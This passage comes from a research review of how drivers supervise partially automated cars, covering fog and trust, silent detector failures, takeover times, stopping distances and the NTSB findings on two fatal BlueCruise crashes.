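If people wanted to take over more often in fog and snow, the cause could therefore be the weather or the extra late braking. The 80% drives could help separate these causes because they took place in both kinds of weather. Two of them are especially well matched, since both showed the participant what the car had detected, and in both the car braked late at the fifth junction and again at the eighth or ninth. Liu and colleagues don't report how the responses to these drives compared. Even that comparison couldn't separate the effect of poor visibility from the effect of feeling in danger.

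The researchers focused on differences between people, sorting 138 participants by how their trust changed into 102 "confident" people and 36 "skeptical" ones. The skeptical group started with less trust, lost it faster when the car braked late, and had less after the car returned to braking smoothly. A statistical model predicted the skeptical group's key presses better, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 for the confident group.

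Pressing the space bar did not stop the car, so participants risked nothing by pressing it too often. It is also hard to say when they were right to press it, because a car that brakes late and hard is unpleasant to ride in but may still have detected everything it needed to.

An earlier experiment, *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020), measured real takeovers in a simulator. Drivers could brake or steer at any time, and the automation resumed once they released the brake. Sixteen people completed eight drives, which varied the amount of traffic, the presence of pedestrians and whether the car highlighted the road users around it. The analysis excluded six participants because their eye-tracking data was poor. Visibility did not vary, so the experiment provides a baseline for fog but does not test its effect.

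Akash and colleagues fitted a model in which each driver's trust is either high or low. Drivers always took over when their trust was low and almost never did when it was high. Pedestrians increased the drivers' workload in the model but had no direct effect on their trust. Liu and colleagues, with many more participants, found that trust was strongly correlated with whether pedestrians were present. The earlier model was based on only ten drivers, so it is weak evidence that a more hazardous scene leaves trust unchanged.

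Low trust and taking over may be less closely linked in fog. If fog makes drivers who trust the car keep watching the road, as Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' results might suggest, some of them may see a reason to brake that they would have overlooked in clear weather, without trusting the car any less.

In *Enhancing safety in conditionally automated driving*, Huang, Fan and colleagues ask whether a takeover request should include more visual information when some hazards are harder to see than others. A driver who takes control in response to such a request is complying with the car. The speed of the response in these experiments shows how well the driver copes after a request, but not whether the driver would have acted without one or ignored one that seemed wrong.

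### Fog makes a car feel faster

Fog can also make drivers feel the need to brake by making the car seem to be going faster. The Max Planck Society's *Foggy perception slows us down* describes a 2012 study by Paolo Pretto and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. Experienced drivers in virtual reality judged which of two scenes was moving faster, one clear and one with reduced visibility. They overestimated speed in fog but underestimated it when the scene lost the same amount of contrast at every distance, as it does through a misted windscreen.

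The drivers' own speeds changed to match. A later experiment with new drivers added an artificial condition called "anti-fog", which hides the nearby road but leaves the distance clear.

| Average speed chosen | First driving experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 85 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Fog | 70 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Equal loss of contrast at all distances | 100 km/h | Not tested |
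| Anti-fog | Not tested | 100 km/h |

Pretto and colleagues attribute the difference to how the scene moves across the driver's view. The road close to the car moves past quickly, while the distant road hardly seems to move. Fog hides mainly the distant road, so most of what the driver can still see is moving fast. Anti-fog hides mainly the near road, and drivers went faster in it, as the explanation predicts.

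In fog, a person driving manually can slow down by easing off the accelerator. A partially automated car may hold its set speed, so the driver has to brake or choose a lower speed. Some drivers may override because the car feels too fast, without any view of how well its detector works. It would be wrong for researchers to treat every such override as a sign of distrust.

This illusion usually leads drivers to slow down, which is safer when they can see less of the road. The Max Planck Society advises drivers to follow the urge to slow down in fog, though their reduced speed may still be too high for the distance they can see. A misted windscreen is more worrying because it makes the car feel slower even though the driver sees less. In many cars the forward camera is behind the same windscreen, so drivers could feel little urge to intervene when both their own view and the camera's are poor.

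Fog seems to have a similar effect on the perceived speed of other vehicles. In *The effect of contrast on pedestrians' perception of vehicle speed* (Sudkamp and Souto, 2023), 104 people online and 56 students in a computer room compared pairs of three-second clips of a car approaching a zebra crossing. In one clip of each pair, the car was clearly visible and travelling at 50 km/h. Participants judged the other car to be slower when the whole scene lost contrast equally, but faster when the loss increased with distance, as in fog. By the earlier formula for contrast, the two simulated fogs correspond to visibility of about 150 and 60 metres. Adding trees or road markings to the scene did not remove the effect of the thinner fog.

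The explanation for drivers can't fully account for this, because someone standing at the kerb doesn't see the whole road moving past. Sudkamp and Souto suggest that a car emerging from fog may appear to accelerate because it gains contrast as it gets closer, but they consider the cause unsettled. If drivers have the same illusion, they might brake earlier for a vehicle approaching a junction in fog. Neither group tested people supervising an automated car, so the effect on overrides is an inference.

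### Who overrides, when, and whether they are right

Differences between drivers probably affect overriding at least as much as the weather does. Drivers who start out skeptical lose trust quickly after an error, and in Akash and colleagues' model, drivers with low trust take over. Driving experience may matter too, since only novices seemed to depend on warnings during the day.

The evidence that people override in response to errors they have noticed is clearer than the evidence that they override because of fog itself. None of these experiments shows the increase in trust that Petersen and colleagues predicted fog would cause. Some evidence suggests that drivers stay more alert in fog or darkness, and the illusion of speed gives them another reason to brake early. This favours the prediction that drivers will intervene early, but mostly because they are alert and uncomfortable, not because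 they have worked out that the detector is performing worse.

That distinction is concerning for cars whose detectors get worse in fog. Alertness helps only if there is something to see, and people seem to learn mainly from errors they can see how much to trust the detector when it reports nothing.

It remains unknown whether the resulting overrides are correct, because none of these experiments reports how each decision compared with what was really on the road. Counting takeovers isn't enough, because a driver who often brakes for shadows in the fog would also have a high count.

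### The missing experiment

No experiment in the evidence both varies human vision and machine accuracy independently and scores every override as right or wrong. A simulator makes it easy to vary the two independently, because the fog on the screen affects only the driver and researchers can decide in advance what the detector will report. The Michigan group has already varied fog and reliability this way, but in the version Petersen and colleagues describe, the detector's only errors were false alarms. The new experiment would also need hazards that the detector misses.

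Each driver would encounter pedestrians and harmless shapes. The detector would report some of them and stay silent for others. The researchers would record whether the driver braked in time. They could use the hits and false alarms to calculate the driver's d′ and the cutoffs after an alarm and after silence, then compare those cutoffs with the rule.

As the table at the start of this section shows, a driver who follows the rule would brake for a larger share of the pedestrians the detector misses when the detector is poor than when it is good, in both clear air and fog. A driver who reacts only to fog would brake for a similar share with either detector. A driver who always relies on the detector would brake for few missed pedestrians in any condition.

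The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in clear air (69% against 89%), the researchers would need about 64 missed pedestrians in each condition, assuming that a different driver encountered each one. Testing the same drivers repeatedly would require fewer people, but drivers who keep encountering missed pedestrians soon stop expecting them to be rare.

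The researchers would need to vary the danger while keeping the fog and the detector the same. They could place a lorry close behind the car in some drives, or change how many points drivers lose for a collision and for a needless stop. They would also need to ask drivers how dangerous each drive felt, to confirm that the change had worked.

Drivers would need to learn how accurate the detector was, either from practice with feedback or from being told. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a wrong decision came from poor judgement or a lack of information. Comparing drivers who know the detector's accuracy in fog with drivers who don't would show how much better information could reduce wrong decisions.

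A cheaper version could run online, with people accepting or rejecting a detector's reports on photographs taken in fog or darkness. It would yield thousands of scored decisions and could include photographs of pedestrians that both people and the detector tend to miss. Because participants would be in no danger, it could test their judgement about the detector but not the effect of danger.

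## Why do drivers miss failures that nothing announces?

To catch a silent failure, such as a missed pedestrian or stopped car, the driver has to look at the hazard in time, recognise it as a hazard, and then act instead of waiting for the car to do so. The chance of all three happening is:

chance of catching the failure = P(looks in time) × P(recognises the hazard after looking) × P(acts in time after recognising it)

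Drivers can miss a failure because they aren't looking, because they look without checking, or because they see the hazard and expect the car to deal with it. If drivers avoided each of these mistakes 80% of the time, they would catch about half of the failures (51%). Making sure that they always looked would raise this only to 64%.

### Eyes off the road

Bainbridge argued that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator experiment in which Greenlee and colleagues looked for such a decline. For 40 minutes, participants pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard. Overall, their performance did not differ significantly between partial automation and manual driving, but it declined more over time with automation.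 They pressed the button more often for harmless events and became worse at telling these from real hazards (in signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell), so a change in how readily they pressed it can't fully explain the decline.

Unlike those participants, who were trying to watch, many drivers look away by choice, according to research reviewed by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites several studies of drivers using partial automation on real roads, including work by Reagan and colleagues from 2021 and 2025. Drivers used phones and in-car screens more, and took longer glances away from the road, than in manual driving. In an earlier crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a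 game on his phone while the car steered.

The comparisons on real roads may exaggerate the effect of automation. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may choose easy stretches where they would look away more anyway. The NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers disengage from driving more when they think the situation is less risky.

Even people whose job is to supervise can look away. In 2018, an Uber test SUV was driving itself, with a backup driver behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. Its detector kept reclassifying the pedestrian, which makes it harder for software to predict where someone is going. The backup driver was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems*. A driver watching the road would have had reason to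 brake on seeing the pedestrian, even without knowing that the software was struggling.

### Looking without checking

A driver can face the road without checking whether the car is responding to what is on it. Researchers call this complacency. It tends to develop when automation has worked well for a long time, because drivers who keep finding nothing wrong see less reason to check.

A long run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it may feel. Suppose a driver has watched the car slow correctly for 100 vehicles ahead. A car that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing this, so the driver can't confidently rule out a failure rate that high. If all 100 were moving vehicles in daylight, the run is hardly any evidence about how the car will respond to a stopped one at night.

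The rarity of hazards also affects what people recognise when they do look. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched short clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people needed only a quarter to half a second of video to answer correctly 80% of the time. When only 1% did, people missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Part of that difference may be because people needed stronger evidence before reporting a hazard, which would be a mistake on a real road, where a miss can kill someone.

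These laboratory participants had no automation to rely on, so the effect of rarity applies to manual drivers too. The novices in the earlier experiment with warnings that appear to float on the road are a closer example of complacency, because they seemed to wait for a warning symbol by day. But we can't tell from their slow responses alone whether they failed to check or checked and misunderstood what they saw.

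### Seeing the hazard and waiting for the car

Some drivers hit an object while looking straight at it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, using automation that was highly reliable but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The driver had to intervene to avoid hitting it.

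Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers gave explicit instructions about the system's limitations and the driver's responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. In the formula, the combined success rate for recognising the hazard and acting on it was at most 72%, even if every driver looked.

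Victor and colleagues conclude that an engaged driver has to understand the need to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel isn't enough. They attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. This is plausible, but eye tracking shows where people looked, not what they understood. Some may have realised too late that the object was stationary.

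The 28% figure is also a poor estimate of how often this would happen on a public road. Drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt, and a garbage bag may not seem worth braking for. Still, the result shows that a driver can meet every visible requirement of supervision and fail to intervene.

Trust may be one reason drivers wait. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019) tested adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Participants used it in a simulator at up to 100 km/h. In the first two 20-minute drives, the system handled every vehicle that cut in or changed lanes. At the end of the third drive, a large trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle that the system was unlikely to respond to.

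Five of the ten drivers with usable data hit the stopped vehicle, including one who never braked. Among the nine who braked, drivers with higher trust ratings tended to brake later, with a correlation of 0.75. This correlation may partly reflect who noticed the danger, because the researchers added up the trust ratings over the dangerous event itself. Drivers held two paddles on the steering wheel to signal distrust, one for moderate trust and neither for complete trust. A driver who noticed the danger early would probably press the paddles and brake early, while one who noticed nothing would count as trusting the system completely.

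Within hours, drivers can become willing to let the car handle a hazard. *Do you trust me?* studied drivers in a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by an experimenter in the back seat. After a couple of hours on public roads, most did not intervene when the car steered around a suddenly revealed hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, although they had not asked about trust in a questionnaire. Not intervening was reasonable because the car was already avoiding the hazard, but a driver who gets used to waiting may also wait when the car does nothing.

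Drivers may wait even when they have no reason to think that the car will respond. Lee and colleagues told 48 drivers that a simulated Level 2 car could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each person drove through a city by day and after dark, both manually and with the hands-off automation, and encountered pedestrians and oncoming cars that might cross their path. When driving manually, most reacted before a potential hazard became an actual one, but with automation they were more likely to wait until it had.

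Drivers may have waited partly because Lee and colleagues asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, and pressing the brake switched it off. Having their hands off the wheel could also have delayed them. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with hands-on than with hands-off automation. In the Leeds simulator, drivers detected hazards later in darkness than by day and were less likely to react to them.

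A driver may notice the failure and still be unable to recover. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulated car reached the limit of its steering system in a bend, and none of the 32 drivers managed to stay out of the oncoming lane. A crash after a silent failure therefore does not prove that the driver was inattentive.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

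The NTSB's 2026 report describes two crashes in which the vehicle recorded where the driver was looking. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at night in clear, dry weather. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered.

| | San Antonio, Texas, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
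| **Time and light** | 9:48 p.m., well-lit road | 3:16 a.m., little direct light at the crash site |
| **Speed at impact** | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| **Time available to see the stopped car** | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if a car ahead blocked the view |
| **Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds** | 4 seconds on the centre screen, 1 second on the road | Towards the windscreen throughout |
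| **Earlier alerts to look at the road** | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| **Monitoring system's assessment in the last 5 seconds** | Attentive | Attentive |

In San Antonio, the Ford driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the centre screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system issued an alert only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the timer. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including the time before the two alerts.

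He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The driver of the Honda died. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped in the middle lane, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Shortly before the crash, another driver who was controlling her own speed had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, so an attentive driver could have avoided it.

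The Philadelphia driver may have been looking at a phone during the five seconds when she appeared to be watching the road. A photograph taken inside the car two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. When their test driver looked at a phone held there, the monitoring system recorded his gaze as directed at the windscreen.

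The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol at the time was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. The crash killed the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius and a driver who had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. Just before the Ford arrived, another car had swerved around the stopped cars. The swerve gave her a clue that something was wrong, but the swerving car may also have hidden the Elantra from her until late.

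Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. A vehicle counted as stationary if the sensors had never registered it as moving. Ford accepted that the system would miss stopped cars at high speed so that it would not brake suddenly for signs, bridges and other objects that the sensors might mistake for them.

Automatic emergency braking could still operate above 65 mph, but only if the combined camera and radar data had a confidence score of 5 out of 5. In Philadelphia, the system first detected the stopped Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the equivalent data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to brake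 for a stationary car at night at such speeds.

In these conditions, the system was almost certain to stay silent whether or not a stopped car was ahead. Its silence therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gave the driver almost no evidence that the road was clear. Under the two-cutoff rule, drivers should have judged the road entirely by what they could see. But the owner's manual did not state that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph. It did warn about reduced performance at night and tell drivers to keep their eyes on the road.

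The NTSB determined that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display, stemming from overreliance on the automation. The Honda's position and the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment and distraction, stemming from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and the distraction was probably a phone. Driving about 27 mph over the limit and a Ford design that allowed such speeding, even in a work zone, contributed.

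The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. The San Antonio driver was sober as far as police could tell, had nearly 12,000 miles on the car and knew how BlueCruise worked, yet he kept looking away after two alerts. In Philadelphia, alcohol, phone use and speed could have caused a similar crash in an ordinary car, so the evidence can't show how much the automation contributed. The NTSB interviewed neither driver. Both crashes fit the first explanation best, because neither record shows that the driver clearly saw a stopped car and waited for the Ford to brake. They also show that a monitoring system can record an inattentive driver as attentive, and the NTSB has asked Ford to correct this.

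### Noticing a gradual decline

A detector can also get worse gradually, for instance as fog thickens or dirt builds up on a camera. Each error may still come without a warning, but a driver who noticed errors becoming more common could start to watch more closely.

A medical experiment tested whether people notice such a decline. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system's recommendations. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired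 each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed reduced reliability. Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. In every block after the first, participants did better than the AI but worse than unaided people, so they rejected some of the bad advice but not enough.

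Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help them catch errors, but it did not improve performance overall. In the last ten cases, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The initial answers of those who answered first stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. This suggests that some participants responded to disagreement with the AI by doubting themselves.

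The early decline in the AI's accuracy was hard to notice. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. The two would disagree in about 26% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, and in 44% when it is 60% accurate. In a block of ten cases, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, and the physician wouldn't know who was right in each one. In the last block, though, the physician would disagree with the AI in eight cases out of ten. It is harder to explain by chance why many participants still didn't report a problem. The stated 96% accuracy may have led them to trust the AI over their own judgement.

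People notice errors more often when they can plainly see the right answer. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with dark and light cells, for example, most participants noticed the errors. The difference between these participants and the physicians resembles the difference between driving in clear air and in fog. A driver who can easily see a pedestrian can tell that the display has missed one. In fog, the driver may see only a dim shape and conclude that the display is right and they are mistaken.

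Some differences between drivers and the physicians should make the decline easier for drivers to notice. Drivers can see the fog, whereas the physicians had no outside sign of trouble until the last block. A driver may also learn from a near miss that the detector has failed, while the physicians weren't told during the task whether their answers were right. But drivers can't tell from thick fog how badly it affects a particular detector, especially if the car also has radar. They also don't give a separate answer for every object on the road, so they may never compare what they see with what the car has detected.

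The largest difference is how often errors occur. The AI made at least one error in every ten cases, but a driver may go a long time without encountering a pedestrian. With the hit rates from the earlier fog example, the detector would have a 23% chance of missing at least one of five pedestrians in clear air and a 92% chance in fog. To learn from those misses, the driver would have to see the pedestrians and notice that the display had not shown them. On an unlit country road, a driver might not encounter five pedestrians in the whole journey.

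## How much time does a driver need to step in, and how much does poor visibility leave?

A driver who realises that the car has missed something still has to take control and avoid a collision. At 110 km/h the car covers about 31 metres per second, and in fog a hazard may be only 100 metres away when it comes into view. Whether the driver can act in time depends on the car's speed and how long the takeover takes.

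### The steps of a takeover

The driver first notices an alert or a problem, then looks at the road, works out what is happening, chooses between braking and steering, makes the first deliberate movement and steadies the car. These steps overlap, since the driver can put their hands back on the wheel while still searching the road.

Takeover time usually means the time from the alert, or from the hazard's appearance, to the driver's first deliberate movement. Researchers often count a movement as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10% of its travel. Takeover time therefore excludes the time spent steadying the car and nearly all of the braking.

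When the vehicle gives no alert, noticing the problem may be the slowest part of stepping in. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people recognised hazards later under automation than when driving manually. Yet they rated their own awareness of the situation higher under automation, so drivers' sense of being ready is unreliable.

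*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations. This suggests that much of the variation in takeover time comes from understanding the situation and choosing a response. Fog probably lengthens both steps, because a driver who looks up may not see what caused the alert.

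### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

| Condition | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| High urgency, such as a collision within 8 seconds | 2.25 s |
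| Medium urgency | 3.03 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| No device in the driver's hands | 2.54 s |
| Device in the driver's hands | 3.61 s |
| Level 2 | 2.14 s |
| Level 3 or higher | 2.80 s |

These rows compare different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain some of the gaps. Comparisons within the same experiment are better evidence of cause. In those comparisons, holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, and people were one second faster the second time they took over. Drivers who got a takeover request were 0.58 seconds faster than those who got none.

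The figure of 2.72 seconds is probably optimistic for a driver facing a first emergency. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, which gave them practice, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Only 34 of the 520 averages come from drivers who were not asked to take over. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may feel too safe to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, though the people in those cars were presumably test drivers already watching the road.

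Drivers also take longer when they have no reason to rush. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulated car to read a newspaper or monitor the system, then resume control in ordinary traffic. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The car would have travelled about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Takeover times were longer and varied more after reading than after monitoring.

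This range doesn't show how fast the same people could have reacted in an emergency. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median takeover takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it. But a driver can also be unhurried because the takeover request doesn't make the danger clear, which could easily happen in fog.

Even in urgent situations, some people take much longer than average to step in. In one experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 3.32 seconds on average in moderate traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would have needed more than 6 seconds.

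### Why a fast response may not be a safe one

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how drivers respond to a short warning. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees worked on a visual task while the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers had told them the system was flawless. A vehicle ahead swerved, revealing crashed cars in the lane, and a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have hit them. A comparison group drove manually and got no alert.

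| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after a request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after a request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after a request | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The peak accelerations combine braking and steering, so a high value means the driver was closer to losing grip. Drivers given 5 seconds to step in reacted sooner but checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The drivers avoided a second crash partly because the researchers had left the next lane empty.

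Acceleration did not differ statistically significantly between the 5-second and 7-second groups, which is unsurprising with only 28 drivers in the analysis. The contrast with manual driving is clearer, because even with 7 seconds, drivers taking over from automation manoeuvred more sharply than manual drivers who had 5. However, the manual groups had usable data from only eight and five drivers.

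A driver whose first movement is quick may therefore have skipped understanding the situation and choosing a response. Zhang and colleagues warn that short takeover times can indicate danger, because they tend to occur when a crash is close.

Drivers need even more time to steady the car. In *Getting the driver back into the loop*, 16 people got either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before taking over. Over the next minute of manual driving, those with more notice controlled their speed better and understood the situation better.

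The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Many experiments use 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the time a driver is likely to need. From ten experiments, they calculate that the suggested budgets allowed 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. That buffer depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tested, since in eight of the ten experiments they recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. A budget can also be too long, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm.

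### What 100 metres of sight allows

To stop before a stationary hazard, the driver needs:

stopping distance = speed × takeover time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 110 km/h, a driver who can see 100 metres ahead reaches a hazard 3.3 seconds after it comes into view. Hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 78 metres to stop the car. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a plausible figure for an attentive driver, the total stopping distance is about 124 metres. With a takeover time of 2.7 seconds, it is 160 metres. The attentive driver would hit the hazard at about 61 km/h and the slower one at about 97 km/h.

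The next table gives the highest speed from which a driver could stop within the distance they can see. Its last column uses the average takeover time for people holding a device.

| Sight distance | 1.5-second reaction | 2.7-second takeover | 3.6-second takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 62 km/h | 47 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 100 m | 96 km/h | 79 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 150 m | 124 km/h | 105 km/h | 94 km/h |

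These limits are generous, since they assume that the car brakes fully as soon as the driver touches the pedal and that the road has enough grip for 6 m/s², which a wet road may not provide. Swerving can take less room than stopping, but the driver needs to know that the next lane is clear, and fog hides traffic behind the car as well as ahead.

A 7-second time budget is even harder to provide. At 110 km/h, the car would have to detect the hazard from 214 metres away. If it could detect hazards only up to 100 metres away, it would have to travel at 51 km/h or less to give the driver 7 seconds.

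### Which alerts can come in time

At 110 km/h in this fog, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to step in needs an alert at least 160 metres before the hazard, which is 60 metres farther than the driver can see.

| What triggers the alert | When it can come | Can the driver stop from 110 km/h? |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening visibility | Before any hazard is near | Yes, by slowing down in advance |
| Radar detecting the hazard beyond the driver's sight | 160 m away or more | Yes, by braking without waiting to see it |
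| A camera that sees no further than the driver | 100 m away at most | No |
| An imminent collision | In the last second or so | No |

A radar alert helps only if the driver acts on it while the road still looks empty. Waiting until the hazard is visible would use up 2 seconds and all of the extra distance the radar provides, but drivers who have learned that most alarms are false have a reason to wait.

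A camera that also sees only 100 metres ahead can't alert a driver early enough to prevent the crash. The alert could still make a distracted driver look up sooner and reduce the speed of the impact. If the car braked automatically on the same detection, it could prevent the crash. Without waiting for a driver to take over, it would need 78 metres to stop, or 93 if the software took half a second to respond.

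The car can also start slowing when it issues the request. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during a 2.7-second takeover, the total stopping distance falls from 160 to about 128 metres. That is still too long for 100 metres of visibility, so the car would have to slow down earlier.

A warning that visibility has become too poor for the cameras could prompt the driver to slow down before an obstacle appears. The warning loses that advantage if it comes just before a crash, as it did in some of the Tesla crashes NHTSA reviewed.

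Timely alerts seem to prevent collisions. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports a Level 3 simulator experiment with 72 people. The probability of a collision was 6% with timely warnings and up to 52% without them. The study is still a draft, and heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warnings.

### Stepping in without an alert

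If no alert comes, the driver has to decide when to step in. Evidence accumulation models describe this as a gradual build-up of evidence against the automation. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, use a version that comes to:

evidence now = evidence a moment ago + (drift rate × mismatch) + random noise

The mismatch is a weighted sum of how far the car's following distance differs from the one the driver would keep, how far its relative speed differs, and how late the journey is running. The drift rate is how quickly a given mismatch adds to the driver's distrust. The driver takes over when this distrust reaches a threshold. Trust sets the starting point, so a distrustful driver begins closer to the threshold.

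Without the noise, and with evidence building at a steady rate, the time to intervene is the distance from start to threshold divided by that rate. In this invented example, the threshold is 12 units:

| | Clear air: 6 units per second | Fog: 3 units per second |
|---|---|---|
| **Distrustful driver, starting at 6** | 1 s | 2 s |
| **Trusting driver, starting at 0** | 2 s | 4 s |

Trust delays the intervention by 1 second in clear air and 2 seconds in fog, because weak evidence takes longer to overcome the same starting trust. Similarly, under the two-cutoff rule, a given belief about the machine shifts the cutoff further when the driver's d′ is low. At 110 km/h with 100 metres of visibility, the trusting driver would reach the hazard before deciding to intervene.

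The evidence that trust affects interventions through the starting point is weak. Zhong and colleagues fitted their model to 29 interventions from a simulator experiment in which 48 participants could switch off the automation at any time. The fitted starting point had little effect on whether people intervened, but the researchers limited its influence by letting it range only from 0 to 10, while the threshold could range from 10 to 100. The participants were also reacting to the car's driving style, not to hazards it had missed.

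Other work supports a role for trust but doesn't show how it works. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), a model of takeover decisions made better predictions when it included trust. Liu and colleagues observed that trusting drivers braked late. Trust could have this effect by changing the starting point, but it could also raise the threshold or slow the build-up of evidence.

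### What fog would change in the model

Fog would reduce what a driver can see of the hazard itself. An approaching object grows in the driver's view, slowly at first and then faster, which researchers call looming. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021) highlights such visual cues as important for predicting how drivers respond to silent failures. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) compared two explanations of how drivers brake when adaptive cruise control fails. One is that drivers compare the looming they see with what they expect while the system is working. The other is that monitoring lowers their arousal and so weakens their response.

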